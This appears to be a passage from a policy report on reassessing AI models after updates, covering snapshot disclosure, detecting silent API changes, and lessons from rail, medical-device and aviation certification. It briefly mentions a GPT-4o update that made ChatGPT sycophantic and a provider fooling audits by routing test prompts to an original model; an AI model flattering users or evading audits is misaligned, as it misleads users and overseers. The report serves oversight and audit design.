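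The first and last rows are compatible because customers have only the provider's word for what an identifier refers to. OpenAI's API offers a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without linking either to a dated snapshot. Anthropic comes closest to linking results to the released version. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions. Even then, a customer cannot verify that the API uses the same weights, system prompt and filters.

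General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies with both an API and a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

The study also covers seven hosts, which run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. On a separate set of four questions, six hosts scored three and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts can lower the precision to save money, which may change the model's answers. Replicate labels each model version with a code computed from its contents, and customers can still request old versions by their codes. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could link evaluations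 to fixed versions if they chose to, though customers must trust Replicate to run the version it names.

Customers may not be free to investigate for themselves either. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it by restricting competitive use. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

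The last row is zero partly because the criterion is strict, since no identifier alone can prove what runs on a company's servers. The row above it shows a more practical problem, which is that eight companies did not name the tested snapshot, though doing so would take one line in a system card.

One person scored all the companies. A coauthor checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies separately, so it is unclear how closely two scorers would agree. The study used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a company that scored zero may still have internal records or have shown information to a regulator. Because the study measures disclosure, it cannot show how often silent updates happen.

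### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers:

- **Capability:** a score or refusal rate on a fixed set of tests moves beyond a stated limit, or a new dangerous capability appears. The provider must do a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
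- **Component:** the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the routing between models. It must log the change publicly within a fixed period.

If a new filter lowered refusals on the fixed tests from 95% to 85%, it could set off both the first and third triggers. A friendlier greeting in the system prompt might set off only the third. The component trigger would fill the largest gap in the retesting rules discussed earlier, which mostly concern the model itself. It is also the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. The other two depend on limits that Abraham and Bucknall illustrate but do not try to settle. Some test prompts would also have to be secret or change regularly, so that providers could not tune a model to them.

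### Detecting a change by asking again

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers. With an open-weight model, they can compare a host's answers with those of the original weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four Llama models in summer 2024 and found differences at 11 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider). With about ten samples per prompt, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried.

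Outsiders can check a closed model for changes only by comparing its current answers with earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with few tokens by using prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied in probability. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but with a tie it switches between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

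The method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples the five prompts three times each and measures how far the answers have moved from the reference. In tests on nine small open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the next best method without access to the model's internals, at a similar cost. Checking hourly with this method would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

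The false-alarm rate is separate from the 90% and depends on where the user sets the threshold. The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever one of the two words is missing from a prompt's three samples. It would almost never miss a tie that had broken completely. But three samples from an unchanged, evenly tied prompt are all the same a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so with five prompts about 76% of checks would raise a false alarm. Requiring all five prompts to give three identical answers would lower this to 0.1%, but could miss a change that left one tie intact. Even at 0.1%, hourly checks would produce about nine false alarms a year.

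When monitoring real services, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight such changes. In one case, a public notice from the host Together AI directly confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

An earlier study by four of the same researchers, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), used the probabilities that some APIs give for each possible next word. It monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

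These methods show that something has changed, but not what, or whether it matters for safety. A new graphics chip can alter the answers slightly. A weaker filter for biology questions might not affect the answers to short, harmless prompts, so a test that uses only such prompts would miss it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the original model, so the prompts should look like ordinary traffic. Detecting a change is therefore a good reason to repeat the safety tests, but detecting none is only weak evidence that the old results still apply.

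### Should providers be able to change filters quietly?

Providers have good reason to change filters quickly, because waiting weeks for a full evaluation while a new jailbreak spreads would leave the product exposed. OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt, before it withdrew the sycophantic update, shows how useful a fast fix can be. Providers also have a reason to keep a new filter secret, since a detailed description could help attackers get around it.

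But a provider can also loosen a filter without announcing it. If a filter that stopped 80% of harmful answers now stops 60%, twice as many reach users, and the published result is out of date. Providers can also miss changes in their own systems. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A log and regular automatic checks would help the company as well as its customers.

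The arguments for speed and secrecy justify making a change before reporting it and withholding the details, but not hiding that the change took place. A provider could update the filter immediately, rerun a short set of safety tests and publish a note within a few days: "12 November: cyber filter updated. Harmful requests blocked: 94%, previously 91%. Harmless requests blocked: 3%, previously 2%." It could also give the technical details to an independent evaluator in confidence. An attacker would learn very little from the note, but a reader of the system card would know that the old figures no longer apply.

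## How other industries assess a changed product

Railway companies, medical device makers and aircraft manufacturers also change products that someone has already assessed. They have written rules for deciding when a change needs a new assessment and what to compare the changed product with. AI developers could adopt some of these rules and learn from two well-documented failures, a hip implant and an airliner.

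### Rail: deciding whether a change is significant

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes to railways. The "proposer", usually the railway company or manufacturer behind the change, first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, and no national rule defines which changes are significant, the proposer uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether this one is. A significant change requires a full risk assessment and an independent check. For other changes, the proposer only has to document the reasons for its decision.

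The table applies the six criteria to OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT sycophantic.

| Criterion | Question | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | How bad is the credible worst case, given the safety barriers outside the system? | Possibly serious, since the model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions |
| Novelty | Is the change new to the industry or the organisation? | Partly, because it added a reward based on users' ratings |
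| Complexity | How complex is the change? | High, because several changes interacted |
| Monitoring | Would the organisation be unable to monitor the change and step in? | Partly, because no release test measured sycophancy, but users noticed within days |
| Reversibility | Would it be impossible to go back? | No, restoring the old version took about 24 hours |
| Additionality | What does the change add to recent ones that the organisation did not consider significant? | Unclear from public information |

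The consequences and complexity are reasons for a full assessment, but the change is easy to reverse, which is a reason against one. The regulation doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two experts could reach different conclusions. But the criteria cover questions that AI developers' capability triggers mostly leave out. For example, an update to a model with downloadable weights would look more significant than the same update to ChatGPT, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

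Additionality prevents a proposer from dividing a large change into small ones that each escape assessment. Anthropic's former rule of comparing each model with the last fully tested one served the same purpose. The rail rule is broader because it counts every kind of safety-related change, so an AI developer applying it would have to consider new tools, looser filters and further training together. It is also vaguer, since the regulation does not define "recent" or set a numerical limit.

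Under a second rule, the proposer can set aside a hazard whose risk is too small to justify further safety measures, but all such risks together must stay below a defined share of the overall risk. If that share is 5% and each small hazard contributes 0.4%, the proposer can set aside 12 of them (4.8%) but not 13 (5.2%). Under their own policies, AI developers generally judge each danger separately and set no such limit.

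### Three ways to accept a risk on the railways

The proposer of a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The proposer can combine these methods, and the independent assessor cannot require a particular one.

If a code of practice covers a hazard, the proposer need not analyse that hazard further. The code must be relevant to the hazard. It must also be widely recognised in the industry, or the proposer must justify it to the assessor. AI has few codes that would meet these conditions, because experts don't yet agree, for example, on which safeguards make a model with strong cyber capabilities acceptable.

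A reference system has to meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change takes place.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- People use it under similar operating conditions.
- It works in a similar environment.

If the reference meets these conditions, the proposer can treat the risks it covers as acceptable and derive safety requirements from the reference's analyses or safety record. If the new system differs from the reference, the proposer must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other two methods. If the proposer can't show this, it must add safety measures for the differences.

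Suppose a new AI version refuses harmful requests as reliably as its predecessor but can also operate a computer unattended. Under these conditions, the developer could use the predecessor to argue that the risk from ordinary chat is acceptable, provided the predecessor has a good record. Computer use would need a separate argument because it is a new function with new interfaces. A version released to ten times as many users, or to children for the first time, could also fail the condition of similar operation even if its weights had not changed.

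The rail rule requires that the reference would still qualify for approval today. This is stricter than the EU's AI code, under which an old model can become a safe reference partly because of its release date. If new jailbreaks made a two-year-old model unacceptable by current standards, a developer following the rail rule could no longer use it to justify a new one.

Explicit estimation uses numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further after showing that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million operating hours. These targets cover electronic systems, including their software, but the proposer must also control design faults through suitable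 safety and quality processes.

The estimate must also be robust, meaning that minor changes in its assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. This condition would be hard to meet with current estimates of catastrophic AI misuse. In the earlier example of an attack that 50 groups attempt each year, uncertainty in one starting figure could change the estimate a hundredfold.

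### The assessor and the duty to warn others

The proposer appoints the independent assessor unless the law already designates one. The assessor can belong to the proposer's organisation, but it normally needs accreditation or official recognition of its competence and independence. It examines the process and the results, then writes a report. The proposer decides how to respond, but must justify and document any disagreement. Finally, the proposer declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

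OpenAI's dissent reports on training runs are similar, since the training team has to answer them. But no outside body has to recognise the dissenters as competent and independent. Accreditation could be useful, although it would require agreement on what an AI assessor should know.

The European Commission also requires a company that learns one of its safety measures is inadequate to inform everyone affected, including the operators of other systems that it knows use the same measure. In AI, a jailbreak that defeats a filter in one version may also work on older versions and on products that other companies have built with those versions. A developer that kept a register of where each filter is used could warn those companies the same day.

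### Medicine: how a chain of comparisons led to a failed hip implant

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and the chain of predicates can go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the current device classes. Clearance means only that the FDA considers the new device no less safe and effective than the predicate, which may never have had a clinical trial.

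*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces this chain for the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry included 95 devices and spanned more than five decades.

DePuy's application concerned three features, and no predicate had all of them.

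| Feature | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Porous surface that bone can grow into | Most predicates with this surface did not have metal moving against metal |
| Metal ball in a metal cup | The chain led back to three hips from before 1976 that were no longer in use because patients needed repeat surgery so often |
| Large ball, 57 to 63 mm across | Some predicates were for partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage |

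Ardaugh and colleagues call these "split predicates". Each feature had a precedent, but the combination was new. One metal-on-metal hip, the original Metasul, had good clinical evidence. But its ball was at most 32 mm across and its cup had a layer of plastic between the metal parts, so its record was weak evidence about the ASR XL.

Problems appeared in registries that track patients after surgery. Between nine months and a year after the operation, Australian patients with the implant needed repeat surgery at 2.62 times the rate of those with other conventional hips (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.11). In England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

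Congress had intended high-risk devices like this one to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. They could use the 510(k) route only until the FDA reclassified them or required premarket approval. In December 2012, 36 years after the law passed, 19 types of high-risk device could still use the 510(k) route. Redberg calls for randomised trials in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), but even premarket approval does not always involve them.

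A long chain can also end at a product with a different purpose. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a 1995 test for illicit drugs that was the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. That software was then the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour began. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database. Change along a chain like this is called predicate creep, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that researchers have linked it to failures of surgical mesh.

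### What a 510(k) for an AI version would miss

Under a rule like 510(k), an AI developer would have to show that a new version has the same intended use as a model already on sale and is no less safe. Most small updates would pass easily. But "general assistant" is such a broad use that the intended-use condition would exclude very little, and a series of updates that each passed could add up to a very different model.

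Split predicates are also a realistic danger with AI models. Suppose model A can write working exploits but has no internet access, while model B can browse the web but can't write exploits. A new model C that does both may be no better than A at exploits or B at browsing, but only C can find a vulnerable website and attack it without help. To catch this, the developer would have to compare C with one reference on tasks that use both abilities. The EU's AI code partly addresses the problem by requiring comparison with a single version.

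The FDA authorised 168 machine-learning medical devices in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) route, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and 50 of the 141 different predicates were not machine-learning devices. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of sick people a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). For the others, outsiders can't properly check how the new device compares with its predicate.

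A chain of ten devices would take 22 years to form at 2.2 years per step, while a chain of ten AI models would take less than two years if each step took 69 days, as between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A comparison rule that looks harmless could therefore fail much sooner in AI.

### Approving medical AI updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes along with the original device. A US law of December 2022 gave these plans a legal basis. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how they work for devices that use AI. The current edition, from August 2025, is final but not legally binding. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, extends the idea to devices in general.

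A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change, and how the changed device should perform
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with acceptance limits set in advance
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

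If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application, even if the change is significant enough to normally need one. This includes updates the software makes to itself. Changes outside the plan are still subject to the ordinary rules.

In a hypothetical example, a program detects 90% of skin cancers in photographs. The manufacturer plans to retrain it for new cameras and will release an update only if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate lies entirely above 88%. An update that detects 460 of 500 cancers in fresh photographs scores 92%, with an interval from 89.6% to 94.4%, and passes. One that detects 450 scores 90%, the same as the original, but fails because its interval starts at 87.4%. The manufacturer would also need a limit on false alarms, since a program could detect more cancers by flagging more healthy skin.

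The FDA also recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The law blocks one form of predicate creep. A competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so those changes can't move the reference.

For a general AI model, the developer could write a similar plan for three months of updates. The plan might cover further training on the same base model, with no new tools or wider permissions. Each update would have to solve fewer than 40 of 100 exploit tasks, and the whole confidence interval for its refusal rate would have to be above 93%. If an update missed either limit, it would need a full round of tests. Agreeing the plan with an outside evaluator beforehand would prevent the developer from choosing limits after seeing the scores.

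The plan covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. This is a bigger problem for a general model than for a skin-cancer program, which can get worse at recognising cancer but can't gain unrelated abilities such as helping people write malware. Further training can give a general model abilities and habits that the training was not meant to produce. For example, a plan for GPT-4o would probably have set no limit on sycophancy.

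Almarie and colleagues found plans in only 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%). The FDA finalised its guidance on 4 December 2024, after most of that year's decisions had been made. Many manufacturers may have been waiting for it, so the low share doesn't show that they consider the plans useless.

A manufacturer also can't promise to control another company's updates. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a provider's new model version can change how a regulated product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same. Such a change may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. A hospital software company that uses a language model would therefore need a fixed snapshot of the model, and enough notice to test a replacement before the provider withdraws it.

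### Aviation: which standards a changed aircraft must meet

Aircraft manufacturers need a type certificate, which is official approval of a design. When they change the design, the US changed product rule determines whether they can keep using the safety standards that applied to the original. In the final version of the rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the Federal Aviation Administration explained that manufacturers were introducing fewer completely new designs and more that made multiple changes to approved ones.

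The present text, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, starts from the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. They apply to the change and to everything it affects. The manufacturer can use older standards in three cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- The newer standard would not materially improve safety, or would be impractical.

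A change to an aircraft is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA also considers all relevant earlier design changes. Applications for large airliners lapse after five years, so manufacturers cannot apply early and keep outdated standards indefinitely.

A similar rule for AI would require today's tests for a new version, even if the developer had assessed the underlying base model years earlier. A new version of a 2024 model, for example, would have to pass tests for emotional reliance that did not exist in 2024. The rule on assumptions would be at least as useful. Suppose a developer assumed that a person would review every action an AI agent takes. The old version took 80 actions an hour, and the reviewer could check 100. If the new version takes 400,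 the reviewer can check only a quarter of them. The change would be significant even if the new version were no more likely to make a mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a derivative of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward, which affected how the plane handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

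The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had relied on assumptions about how quickly and correctly pilots would respond to an unexpected movement of the tail surface. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to this movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several other alarms, so the pilots faced a more confusing situation than the pilots in the simulator had.

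The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported the following month. It found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that separate groups had each received only fragments of information about it. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if its technical staff had fully understood the system. It recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

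The inquiries also noted that the FAA had excused the 737 MAX from parts of a newer standard for cockpit alerts, accepting that full compliance would be impractical. A single exception like this can be reasonable, but exceptions, like changes, can accumulate over decades of derivative designs.

AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model, its tools and its monitor separately, because the success rate of a monitor or a filter depends partly on the model. They would come closer to what the panel recommended if they tested the monitor with the new model, under realistic faults and with the people who would have to respond.

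### Reform of the changed product rule

After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to review the rule. An advisory committee published its recommendations in December 2024, and the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) followed on 8 July. Most of the addendum is about definitions, which shows how hard it is to say when a derivative has become a new product.

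The committee wants the FAA to use a "reference type design" when deciding whether a design needs a new type certificate. The FAA would compare the whole resulting aircraft with this reference instead of looking only at the latest change. The committee also recommends a repeatable method for finding every area that a change affects, and a process for public comment on exceptions for impractical standards.

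An international group of regulators objected that an earlier definition of a "product level change" was complex and imprecise. The group expected the wording to make decisions more subjective and possibly reduce the number of changes that counted as significant. The committee replaced it with a shorter definition. AI developers that define "significantly more capable" could similarly test a proposed definition by applying it to their past releases and counting how many would have required a full assessment.

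More than seven years after the second crash, these changes were still only recommendations. AI developers can revise their own policies within months, which helps when a rule turns out to be wrong. But aviation's slower process lets outsiders object to a draft before the definition takes effect.

### Computer security: maintenance or re-evaluation

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory evaluates one exact version, and a certification body issues a certificate for it. If the product changes, the developer writes an impact analysis that describes each change and its effect on the security evidence.

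For a minor change, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version through maintenance, without another laboratory evaluation. A major change requires re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results for parts that the change does not affect. Several minor changes can together count as a major one.

The laboratory has to examine a product again to show that it resists attacks discovered since its evaluation, even if the product is unchanged. Maintenance does not show this. AI developers could make the same distinction. A refusal rate measured in March may still be accurate in November for the same prompts, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks invented in October.

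The split between minor and major changes works well for the software around a model. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, engineers can trace the affected code and show that the security functions have not changed. A new filter would be a major change, but it would not invalidate tests of the bare weights.

Further training is different because it can change millions or billions of weights at once, and engineers can't yet trace which behaviours each change affects. An update meant to improve French could also alter refusals in English. On a strict reading, almost every new set of weights would therefore be a major change. Automated tests could show that many behaviours had stayed much the same in the cases sampled, but they couldn't prove that any part of the model was unaffected.

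Under Common Criteria, a security patch creates a new version of the product, so customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version that is not yet certified. This problem would be worse in AI. The approach suggested earlier for urgent filter updates, in which the developer makes the fix first and tests it soon afterwards, would avoid it.

### AI standards

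AI standards so far are less specific about new versions than the rules for rail and aviation. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It recommends documenting tests, monitoring systems in use, planning for change and involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and it does not specify which changes require a new assessment. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for a revision, mainly to remove references to topics such as misinformation and diversity.

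NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, from January 2026, is more useful for comparing two versions. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A developer could use it to decide which settings to keep the same and what to disclose. It does not set a score at which a version becomes too dangerous, and it does not cover human trials or expert attacks.

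ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires organisations to assess risks at planned intervals and when significant changes are due, using a process that gives consistent and comparable results. Each organisation defines its own process and acceptable level of risk. An outside auditor can certify compliance, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

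That certificate applies to the company's management system, not to a particular model, so it is closer to certifying a railway's management than approving a new train. It can show that Anthropic has a procedure for assessing significant changes, but not that Fable 5.2 is as safe as Fable 5.1.

### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Trigger | Reference | Evidence | Independent judge | Guard against accumulated change |
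|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rail regulation | Change that the proposer considers significant on six criteria | Similar system, proven in use and still approvable | Code of practice, comparison or risk estimate | Recognised assessor, sometimes internal | Counts recent changes not judged significant |
| US 510(k) | New device, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Device legally on the market | Comparison, often without a clinical study | FDA | Weak, since the reference can move with each device |
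| Change control plan for medical AI | Planned update | Limits approved in advance | Tests set out in the protocol | FDA, before the updates | Limits on each update, and later devices use the version before them as predicate |
| US changed product rule | Any change to an approved design | Current standards, with exceptions | Proof that the change and affected areas comply | FAA | Considers earlier design changes |
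| Common Criteria | Any change to a certified product | Certified version | Impact analysis, or re-evaluation | Certification body, with a laboratory for major changes | Minor changes can add up to a major one |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Periodic review or significant change, which the organisation defines | The organisation's own criteria | Documented tests and risk assessments | Recommended by NIST; auditor for ISO certification | No specific limit |
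| Frontier AI practice | Mostly the developer's judgement of a capability gain, plus periodic reports | Previous version, human baseline or threshold | Benchmarks, expert attacks and some human trials | Mostly the developer, with outside testers it chooses | Partial, such as comparison with a fixed baseline |

AI developers could most easily adopt a cumulative record of every safety-related change since the last full assessment, including changes too small to require new tests at the time. They could also adopt the rail rule that a reference system must still be acceptable, and set acceptance limits before testing, as medical manufacturers do. None of these practices requires knowing how often an AI system will fail.

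Other features depend on the product having a narrow use. A manufacturer can plan updates to a skin-cancer program because doctors know what a correct answer is and which patients the program serves. An AI model built for a single job, such as transcribing consultations, could have a similar plan. A plan for a general assistant could cover specific risks, but not everything people might do with it.

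Numerical targets work only if engineers can count failures and attribute them to a product. Surgeons record each repeat hip operation and the implant involved, so a registry could show that the ASR XL was failing. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which version. AI incidents are also harder to compare over time. The Australian data covered the first nine months to a year after surgery. At the Fable pace, Anthropic could replace a model about four times in that period. Shared incident reports that include the exact version would help with accidents and common misuse, but there would still be too little data on rare catastrophes.

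Engineers can reuse earlier evidence only for the parts of a product that a change does not affect. Replacing a train's seats does not normally affect its brakes, but training a model to write better code may change which requests it refuses. AI developers therefore have to retest more widely after a small change than engineers in these industries do, unless research makes it possible to show which behaviours an update has not changed.

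Regulatory approval would also have to be faster than it is in medicine. The median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days, more than twice the time between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. At that pace, reviewing every version would either slow releases considerably or leave the regulator assessing models that developers had already replaced. A regulator could instead approve a developer's test plan and limits once or twice a year, then review only the versions that miss a limit or fall outside the plan.
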